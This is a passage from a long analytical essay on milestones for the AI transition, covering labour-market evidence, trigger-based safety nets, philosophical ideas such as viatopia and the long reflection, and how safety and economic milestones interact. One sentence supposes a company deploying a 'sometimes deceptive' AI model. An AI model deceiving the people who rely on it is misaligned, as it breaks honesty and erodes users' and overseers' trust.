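Employment rates by age and occupation help track all four dangers, since people who lose their work also lose income, pay less tax and have less bargaining power. The rates are also published quickly, and the official American figures for November 2026 came out on December 4. But a national survey reaches so few people in narrow groups, such as 23-year-old bookkeepers, that their measured employment rate jumps around by chance.

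Even perfect indicators couldn't show that the economy had permanently passed a test, because an economy that copes with AI in offices may not cope with robots five years later. A developer can test a model before release and withhold it if it fails, but a country can't try out mass automation on a copy of its economy. A year without disruption is also weak evidence that the economy can cope if AI has automated little so far.

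A stress test is the closest thing to a direct check of whether the economy could cope. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes that a small government unit test the institutions that would have to absorb the shock. The unit could estimate, for example, how many banks would survive if a fifth of the office workers with mortgages lost their jobs. The estimate would still depend on guesses about how fast the jobs disappear.

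### Young workers

The most detailed evidence so far comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up.

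They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

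Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to hand over tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to help them work.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused this, although it looks like what AI would do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The data can't show whether the gap narrowed because something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or because AI is good at exactly the things people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

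Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their employment of young people, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, leaving about 17 to explain. The reversal was complete by late 2022, so it can't explain the decline after that.

The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, where the margin of error included zero. The 19% may therefore be far too high for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They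 call their findings descriptive, not causal, and now update the main results every month.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern to the payrolls. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that postings in the most exposed American occupations have fallen relative to others since late 2022, mostly for junior jobs. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of ADP's clients. It doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because exposure measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone uses it there.

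AI companies can see how people use their models. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, OpenAI found that its more senior and more intensive users mostly use its coding agent, while individual users mostly stay with chat. A shift from asking for advice to handing over whole tasks might be an early warning of job losses. But a lawyer who delegates research to an agent may take on more clients. Companies also can't see how people use their rivals' models.

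Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant impact on the American labour market so far either. A month earlier Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned that lasting job loss might be inherent to the technology. Both could be right, since Amodei was talking about the future.

### Call centres

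If AI is replacing people anywhere, call centres are a likely place. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that, going back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

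Yet the Philippine industry says it is growing. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both findings can be true, because the Philippines can win a larger share of a shrinking business. The decline began in rich countries, whose companies may have moved some of the work to Manila. Revelio's figures also run into 2026, while the Philippine ones stop at the end of 2025.

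AI could raise or lower employment. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a call centre would need 13% fewer people to handle the same number of calls, or 15% more calls to keep all its staff. Cheaper service might bring in those calls. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune in May that offshore workers could also gain new customers if AI handled language differences.

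A fall in Philippine employment next year wouldn't prove much about AI either. American politicians are trying to bring call centre work back to the United States, and clients may delay expanding in the Philippines before any law takes effect. AI is a plausible cause of some of the global decline, given its timing, but we can't tell how much from the headcount.

Total employment also doesn't show how people fare after leaving a job, because it counts everyone who finds another one equally, whatever it pays. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

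### Support that starts by itself

A trigger-based policy sets an indicator, a threshold and a response in law before anything goes wrong. When the indicator crosses the threshold, support starts without another vote. This is attractive when politicians are slow to act. OpenAI has proposed safety nets that work this way, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*.

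The United States has had such a policy since 1970. The Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Under one trigger, which states can choose whether to adopt, people get up to 13 more weeks of benefits once two conditions hold. The state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months, and it must be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. (10% higher here means 6.6% instead of 6%, for example.)

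Suppose a state has 4% unemployment and AI begins to push it up by 0.3 points a month. The monthly rate passes 6.5% in the ninth month, but the three-month average doesn't pass it until the tenth, and officials publish that figure in the eleventh, when unemployment is already 7.3%. Averaging over three months prevents a single unusual reading from setting off the trigger, but it also delays the trigger when the rise is real.

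Suppose the rate levels off at 8% and stays there because the jobs have gone for good. After about two years, the rate is no longer 10% higher than in either earlier year, so the extra benefits stop even though nobody has found work. The rule suits a recession, in which unemployment rises and then falls, but it would fail in the lasting decline in employment that worries people most about AI.

A hurricane or a banking crisis could push unemployment over the threshold even if AI played no part. Such a false alarm hardly matters if the threshold triggers unemployment benefits, because someone who loses a job to a hurricane needs money too. It would matter if the threshold triggered a tax on AI or limits on its use. Anthropic says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if AI drove disruption to around 10% unemployment. The United States reached that level in 2009 and passed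 it in 2020, both times for reasons unrelated to AI.

The misses are more worrying. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, even though about 120,000 fewer people were in work. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by a million, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. If the same share of adults had stayed in the labour force and no more of them had found jobs, the rate would have been 5.0%.

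These figures don't show that AI drove people out of the labor force. Some will have retired, and most of the drop in participation had happened by January. Economists disagree about whether the report was bad. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one who called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want work have it, though hourly pay had risen only 3.0% in a year when inflation was about 3.7%. The case shows that an unemployment trigger can move further from its threshold while fewer people have jobs.

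A national trigger would also miss the young workers in the ADP study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of that sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that exposed group equals about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Even if every missing worker were unemployed, the overall unemployment rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

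The data can also be wrong or missing. When the Bureau published the November figures, it also cut its estimate of the jobs employers had added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. It has no household figures for October 2025 because the government was shut down, so a rule that needed three consecutive months of data would have been missing one.

A government could use several indicators together. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes an "AI Dividend" whose payments start after a sustained fall in labour force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a jump in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. How a law combines such triggers greatly affects how often it misses crises or gives false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators misses 40% of real crises and gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years, and that their errors are independent. If any one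 of them is enough, the rule misses 6% of crises but gives a false alarm in 27% of ordinary years. If all three must agree, false alarms drop to one ordinary year in a thousand, but the rule misses 78% of crises.

It makes sense to start cash support when any one indicator shows trouble, because starting it by mistake costs fairly little and it is easy to end. Restrictions on AI need better evidence, including some reason to think that AI is causing the trouble.

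### Stages without thresholds

AI Frontiers' roadmap groups policies by stage. In the near term, governments would use wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, and schemes like Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which supports firms that cut hours instead of staff. In the medium term, they would reform taxes and subsidise work such as teaching and elderly care. In the long term, they would give citizens a share in AI companies and provide more services for free.

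The order is sensible, but the roadmap sets no numerical thresholds for when one stage ends, and the stages are expected to overlap across industries. A finance minister who didn't want to raise taxes could therefore claim for years that the medium term hadn't begun. The roadmap also cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, its effects will be hard to tell apart from those of an ordinary recession.

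In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposes a sequence: better measurement, then incentives to keep people in work, then long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. The essay doesn't set thresholds, but the framework Anthropic released with it has three tiers, which begin when unemployment reaches about 5%, reaches about 10%, and exceeds historical peaks. Anthropic also wants governments to track participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, which would help with the problem in the November figures.

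Some policies have to start before any threshold is reached. Anthropic wants to give Americans investment accounts now, because savings take time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,276 after five years and $2,653 after twenty, so an account opened once the crisis is obvious would have grown little by the time its owner needed it. Tax reform and working payment systems also take years to put in place, so a trigger is best used to turn on a programme that already exists.

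Anthropic also acknowledges that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one, by tying income more tightly to jobs that aren't coming back. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, likewise separates short-lived unemployment from lasting scarcity of work. For the first year or so, the two could look identical in the data.

### Would ordinary unemployment insurance do?

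The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* calls for repairing unemployment insurance instead of inventing special programmes. The pandemic showed how badly the system copes with a surge of claims, and many people don't qualify or can't easily apply. The main advantage of repairing it is that nobody has to prove that AI took a particular job, which would often be impossible, for instance when a clerk's employer goes bankrupt because a competitor uses AI. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI on similar grounds for suggesting help tied to displacement in specific industries.

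Others think even this is too much. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. But Anthropic cites research that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. The objection would also be much weaker if there were few jobs to find.

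Retraining has a weaker record. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, although short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Deciding what to train people for is a harder problem when AI keeps getting better at the new jobs too. If institutions hold AI to a slow pace, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, there may be time to work this out by trial and error.

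*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a theoretical reason why support for workers might not be enough. In the model by Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), a firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, while the loss of that worker's spending falls mostly on other firms. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and only a tax on automation prevents this, not retraining or a basic income. The result depends on AI displacing people faster than they can find new work, which the evidence from 2026 doesn't show.

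That evidence does suggest a gap in ordinary unemployment insurance. It protects people who have lost a job, but the clearest warning sign so far concerns young people who never got one. Anthropic's plan would pay them a basic allowance after a documented search for work, but only in its second tier, at around 10% unemployment. A large drop in hiring of young people might raise the national unemployment rate by only a percentage point, so the allowance should have its own trigger, based on the employment rate of people in their early twenties.

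## Milestones that lie beyond superintelligence

Suppose both milestones are reached. Human-level AI helps researchers make superintelligence safe, and people who lose their jobs keep an income and a vote. Someone still has to decide what to do with the new power, and some decisions, such as who may settle other star systems, could be irreversible. A few philosophers have tried to describe the state that the earlier milestones should lead to, without specifying what the ideal society would be.

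### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes three phases for humanity: reach existential security, reflect for a long time, then achieve its potential. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of that potential, whether through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

Existential security is a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* quotes a calculation by Ord that shows why staying low is the demanding part. If the risk remained at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only about 5% of its current age. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century (to 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks would never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%.

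Ord distinguishes between fighting the latest fire and making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. Safe human-level AI mostly does the first. It could get people past one dangerous technology, but another might follow, and a civilisation that had survived by luck would be just as exposed to it. Ord thinks lowering the risk in every century may be easier than it sounds, because an institution that is good at spotting new dangers can keep spotting them for a long time. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

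### The long reflection

In Ord's second phase, people work out what is valuable before they do anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of this idea, several from interviews with MacAskill. In one, he imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compares this to someone thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that time.

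MacAskill's main reason is that clever, well-meaning people have often been badly wrong. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an aligned AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to offer arguments and people to make the judgements, perhaps gradually handing more of those judgements over to AI.

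### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A long reflection is one form viatopia could take. He no longer assumes the reflection has to be long, since superintelligence could do a huge amount of thinking in a short time.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. If the bad future were worth -50 instead,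 the expected value would be 34 and the society would not qualify.

The two definitions don't quite match. A society certain to end up with a future worth exactly 50 would pass the numerical test even though it had no chance of a near-best future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. MacAskill's alternative, for people who don't think value can be measured like this, is closer to the original idea. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

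Some of the features MacAskill proposes would help a society whatever its goals. He calls them societal primary goods, after John Rawls's term for things that any rational person wants. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Other features help a society choose its direction. People should be able and willing to examine their values, better arguments should win over time, and many futures should remain possible. The institutions that protect all this should be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

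In a February 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he agreed with the host, Rob Wiblin, that a constitutional convention is a good comparison. In 1787, a few dozen delegates spent nearly four months designing the American system of government. They set up a procedure that later generations could use to change the country, whereas a constitution that gave one family absolute power would have left much less room for change.

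Utopians would decide now what future to aim for. Someone convinced of classical utilitarianism, for example, might build an AI that maximises happiness and hand the world over to it. The opposite extreme is to solve the most obvious problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopia. MacAskill objects that this approach gives no way to choose between problems when many arrive at once. For example, faster AI might cure diseases sooner but also raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Wiblin replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, a piecemeal reformer could surely treat that as a near-term problem and put it first. The approaches differ more clearly over problems that do not yet harm anyone. Most reformers would give low priority to a rule about who may claim other galaxies, but someone might already own those galaxies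 by the time the rule became urgent.

### Three test cases

One group might win the race to superintelligence, disarm everyone else, and rule so competently that nobody could cause extinction. There is a serious argument for this outcome, since the world might be safer if fewer groups could release a bioweapon or a misaligned AI. Whether it would count as existential security depends on the rulers, because Ord treats a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

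The rulers might turn out well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions that a surprising number of its draft readers thought even a dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing what is valuable. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* gives a related reason for guarded optimism: people tend to improve under good circumstances, and near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances anyone could have.

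MacAskill expects any single ruler to have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. People who seize total power are also not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show, and they have no equals to argue with. His argument seems more convincing because, although secure power might make a ruler less fearful, it also removes everyone who could point out a mistake and make the ruler listen. Such a world would be a viatopia only if one group's uncorrected judgement were good enough to achieve half the value of the best feasible future. David Mathers pointed out in a comment that MacAskill's essay didn't mention concentration of power, but it was the first thing MacAskill discussed in the interview a month later when asked what a viatopia would need.

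The opposite case is a plural world that keeps every option open and never settles anything. A reader of Forethought's newsletter favours this and suggests viatopia "all the way down", in which even people living aeons from now would treat their answers as provisional. But those people might also never act on their answers. If most of the possible value lies in what people could build around other stars, a civilisation that debates what to build until the stars burn out would lose nearly all of that value.

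But a world can leave the final question open and still let communities act on their own answers. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities live by their own ideals, anyone can leave, and no community may impose its ideals on the rest. People can then see which ideals work. This world could plausibly be a viatopia. It does have to settle the right to leave, though, and somebody has to be strong enough to enforce that right without becoming the ruler in the first case.

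A commenter called Simon suggested that the third case might be the best route. Several superintelligences would compete, and governments would tax externalities, the harms that a deal does to people outside it. Simon argued that markets without such failures maximise social welfare, so the remaining work would be to design competition law and taxes that superintelligence can't get around.

Ord replied that the economics doesn't show this. The first welfare theorem is only that an ideal market reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A market could be efficient in this sense even if one person owned nearly everything while 8 billion lived in misery. The second theorem is that a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if a government first redistributes wealth, and most of what makes the outcome good may come from that redistribution. Simon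 accepted this and added redistribution to the plan. Redistribution matters even more after automation, because people whose labour is worthless have nothing else to sell.

Markets also underfund things that everybody values a little. Suppose a million people each care a thousandth as much about a dollar spent on ending poverty as about a dollar spent on themselves. None of them would donate alone. But if they all had to give a dollar, each would lose $1 and see a million dollars go to the poor, which each of them values as much as $1,000 spent on themselves. MacAskill doubts that superintelligence would solve this by itself, because each person would still gain by dropping out. Some might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the poor, so that they had no reason to join. The market could be a good part of a viatopia, but it needs a government that can tax the owners of superintelligence.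 Securing that ability to tax is a large part of the economic milestone.

### Why the earlier milestones may not be enough

If a safe, rich and free society were already close to the best one possible, there would be little need for milestones beyond superintelligence. MacAskill calls the view that such a society is close to the best "easy eutopia". He thinks it is the common-sense view, and admits that viatopia wouldn't be very interesting if it were true.

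He objects that a near-best future is a narrow target. *The case for trying to make good futures better* argues that reaching one requires the right answer to every important moral question, and puts the odds near one in ten. For example, if there were ten such questions and people had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, they would get all ten right only 11% of the time.

Some of these questions concern beings that can't speak up for themselves. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't strike or organise. A company could design digital minds that never complain, even if they were mistreated.

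Forethought doesn't expect survival and wealth to lead people to the right answers. People agree today that health and freedom are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last, just as two people who set out from the same place are close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Getting richer doesn't reliably make people more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion a year.

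An objective moral truth, if there is one, might help people converge on the same values, but Forethought thinks it would probably strike most people as alien, so they might learn it and not want to act on it. If there is no such truth, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with the same ones.

MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, given survival, is 5% to 10% of what it could be. If he is right, surviving achieves, in expectation, only a tenth to a fifth of the 50% that defines a viatopia.

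This standard is very demanding, however. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world could have a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value and still be far better than today's, and its joy and freedom would be real. How much the shortfall matters depends on whether value keeps growing with the number of good lives. People who think it does will regard a happy civilisation that stays on Earth as an enormous loss, while those who mainly want nobody to starve or be murdered have much less reason to look beyond the earlier milestones.

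### Would anyone recognise it?

Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, aiming for viatopia instead achieves nothing or does harm. Wiblin raised a similar worry with MacAskill, that the idea might be slightly vacuous. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework for organising thought, but that it still rules some things out, such as handing the world to an AI with one fixed moral theory.

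That reply shows the idea has some content, but it doesn't make a viatopia recognisable. Nobody can measure the expected value of a civilisation, so nobody could confirm that a society had reached 50%. People can check some parts of the idea, such as whether a government can still lose an election or whether a minority can leave. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* claims that people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve. If so, a list of conditions that no society should get stuck in would be a more usable milestone than the full idea.

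### The price of keeping options open

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Within a few decades, millions of small choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson would call that control "world government". People might also come to like a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting in their own interests.

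Ord wants a much looser arrangement, with only the binding international rules needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. That answers Hanson's objection if the aim is to prevent a few catastrophic acts, but it wouldn't stop gradual cultural change from closing off options. Viatopia fares better because it doesn't require society to stop changing and the reflection could be short. Some disagreement may remain under any institutions. As a reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* points out, Hanson doesn't particularly want present values to shape the distant future, and preserving the chance for them to do so is much of the point of a long reflection.

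Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts that keeping options open is worth as much as people assume. The usual argument for it is that wiser descendants will be able to choose better. But a world run by careful, altruistic thinkers has already avoided most of the worst futures, which are more likely to come from worlds where something went wrong and such people never got control. On this view, some of the effort that might go into preparing for reflection would do more good preventing particular disasters now.

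### If people never agree

Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, questions whether better arguments can win when people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that they often use moral views to gain status. AI advisers might make this worse. Dai's solution would be a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that convinced everyone, but there is no sign of one.

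MacAskill's main reply is that people may not have to agree if they can trade. Suppose one group wants to protect life on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people. The first group could keep everything nearby, the second could have the rest, and each might get 99.99% of what it wanted. This is another reason to spread power widely, since a group with no power has nothing to trade.

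Trade helps much less when groups want the same resources. Suppose two groups both want as many happy lives as possible but disagree about what happiness is, and each values the other's kind of life at a tenth of its own. If they split the universe evenly, each gets 50% of what it wants from its own half and 5% from the other, for a total of 55%. With ten such groups, each gets only 19%. A kind of life that all the groups valued highly would improve on this, but MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't one.

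Trade also rewards threats. If opponents of factory farming will pay farmers to stop, someone can threaten to open an especially cruel farm unless those opponents pay, and the opponents may not be able to tell whether they are dealing with a real farmer or a blackmailer. MacAskill calls this his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade, and thinks designing a system that allows good bargains without rewarding extortion will take substantial work.

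## How the milestones depend on one another

People who have lost both their jobs and their political influence have nothing to trade, so a world built on bargains depends on the economic milestone. Many milestones are connected, but not always in the same way. If A and B are two milestones, there are four possibilities:

- B requires A if it can't happen without it. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on AI training until they can find the chips.
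- A makes B easier if it improves the odds. AI that is good at drafting tax law would help a government share the gains from automation, though governments have written tax law without it for centuries.
- A substitutes for B if either would do the job. People with enhanced abilities could do the alignment research that planners hope to get from AI, so a plan may need only one of the two.
- A competes with B if they need the same time, money or goodwill. A legislature near the end of its session may have time for a law on AI testing or a law on unemployment benefits, but not both.

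Two milestones can help each other in one respect and compete in another, and safe AI and the economic transition do both.

### What safe AI does for the economy

AI can cause job losses without being safe, because a company can replace its clerks with a model that is sometimes deceptive. Supporting the clerks afterwards comes much closer to requiring safe AI, because support is far more affordable if automation doubles output than if output stays the same. Output is unlikely to double unless AI systems run many important services, such as banks and power stations, and a few serious accidents could lead governments to stop AI from running them.

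In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, and Plan A relies on the same idea. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and a citizens' dividend raises the average person's real wealth by about as much. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that governments limit growth by capping computing power and issuing tradable permits for it, and use the proceeds to pay for the dividend. The permits therefore both restrain AI and support people who have lost their jobs, but a government short of money would have a reason to issue more of them.

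Success with safety could also make the economic transition harder. Unreliable models create jobs for people who check their work, and employers need fewer of these people as researchers make AI more honest and dependable.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses philanthropy, progressive taxes and finding new roles for employees, all as ways to buy time. He hopes that AI will eventually help people restructure markets to work for everyone. The later part of the economic transition may therefore depend on safe and very capable AI, while the earlier part, when many people first lose their jobs, has to go reasonably well without it.

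### What the economy does for safe AI

An economic crisis wouldn't prevent alignment research, and might even help it by cutting investment in new chips. The greater danger is to politics. Amodei warns that job losses and inequality could leave people dealing with AI's other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest.

An economic crisis could increase public demand for limits on AI, which might help safety, but it could also leave the government less able to set good ones. Good limits require officials who can write technical rules, negotiate with rivals and keep the rules in force for years. Public anger may also focus on the wrong problems. Amodei thinks much of the current backlash does, such as complaints about the water that data centres use, and he regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for economic anxiety. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement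 expects politicians to compete to offer the simplest answer, which might be a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover could slow development, or it could give one president control of the most powerful AI in the country.

Economic disruption could also spread across borders. Kokotajlo asks how the situation would look from Russia if American companies had taken its jobs. Americans might hope for a basic income from their own government, but Russians couldn't expect one from Washington. Russia's leaders would still have nuclear weapons and might fear that AI was about to make those weapons useless. An economic plan that covered only Americans could therefore undermine the international cooperation that a safety plan needs.

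Prosperity can also make AI harder to restrain. Amodei says that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and that this much money has made even simple restraints hard to impose. Data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. If every household also received a dividend from AI, a pause might reduce everyone's payments.

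Kokotajlo thinks this dependence could help. Under Plan A, if the deal between the United States and China broke down, both countries would lose the computing capacity they had built since signing it. Each year of growth would give them more to lose, and so a stronger reason to keep the deal. People tend to defend whatever arrangement pays them, so it matters a lot whether governments agree on limits before or after households come to rely on the money.

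Wide deployment spreads AI's benefits and gives developers evidence from ordinary use, but it also brings in revenue for the next model and gives rivals a reason to hurry. Lockwood quotes Amodei, who predicts that the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" and says the only solution is legislation. Lockwood agrees that companies have limited financial incentive to slow down. By selling a safe model widely, a company may reach one milestone but leave everyone less time to reach the next.

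### Whose job goes first

Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. He thinks the world would be much better off if they automated other jobs first and AI research last.

He also gives a technical reason to expect the order he dislikes. AI systems still need far more examples than people do to learn a new task, and AI research can supply them. An AI company can have thousands of employees record how they work, have hundreds of thousands of agents try out ideas, and see which ideas led to better models. That kind of feedback is much harder to collect on, say, a politician's decisions.

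His main worry is a large gap between what the companies have and what everybody else has or even understands. The order in which AI replaces jobs also matters for the economic milestone. If AI replaced accountants and drivers first, governments would see the job losses and could repair their benefit systems while AI was still improving at an ordinary pace. If it replaces AI researchers first, governments might see no unmistakable sign of trouble until a system can do almost anyone's job.

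Under Kokotajlo's preferred order, other people would lose their jobs sooner, possibly before there was enough growth to support them, which might make the economic transition harder. That seems acceptable if the losses are gradual, since a country can learn how to support unemployed workers, such as accountants, while there are still few of them.

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* takes automated AI research seriously but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, mass unemployment could come years after AI research is automated, which would give governments longer to prepare.

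### Multiplying the chances

When a good outcome requires several milestones, it can be unlikely even if each milestone is likely. For example, with invented numbers, people might have a 70% chance of getting safe human-level AI, an 80% chance of avoiding an economic catastrophe if they do, and an 80% chance of aligning superintelligence if they manage both. The chance of achieving all three would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%.

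Each step is likely to succeed, but the plan as a whole is more likely to fail than to succeed. Raising the first step's probability of success from 70% to 80% would bring the plan's to 51.2%, while raising either of the others from 80% to 90% would bring it to 50.4%. The first step, which is the weakest, is therefore a slightly better place to gain ten points, unless they are harder to gain there.

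This calculation works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying separate estimates can give a different answer. Suppose that half of all possible worlds have competent governments and careful companies, and that each of three steps succeeds in them with probability 0.9. The other half are badly run, and each step succeeds with probability 0.5. The average for each step is 0.7, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.343. But all three steps succeed with probability 0.729 in the competent worlds and 0.125 in the badly run ones, so the true chance is the average of these, 0.427.

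The simple multiplication is too pessimistic because each success is evidence that the world is competent. After one success, the probability of a competent world rises from 50% to about 64%, so the chance of passing the next step is about 76%. After two successes, the chance of passing the last step is about 81%. Multiplying 0.7 by these two chances of passing gives 0.427 again. A failure at the first step would lower the probability of a competent world to about 17%.

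No world in this example has a 42.7% chance. Bates makes the related point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages can mislead when people multiply conditional probabilities that might be wrong by orders of magnitude. A planner would want to find out which kind of world they are in, because a plan that suits a competent government may be useless to an incompetent one.

Competition between milestones has the opposite effect. Suppose two milestones each have a 70% chance of success, but achieving the first uses up political goodwill and lowers the chance of the second to 60%. The chance of achieving both is then 42%, rather than the 49% it would be if they were independent.

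### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, calls a common misuse of such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. The same method would then have given him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

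Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in chains like this. People estimate each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, or they assume it but adjust their estimate too little. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. For example, six stages that each have a 95% chance of success have a 74% chance of all succeeding, but someone who cautiously puts each at 80% will get 26%.

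All three mistakes are easy to make with milestones. The figure of 0.448 leaves out any route to a good outcome other than the main plan. Alignment might turn out to be easy enough for people to do without using AIs as researchers, or people might enhance themselves during a long pause. If such routes have a 20% chance of working when the main plan fails, the total probability of a good outcome rises to about 0.56.

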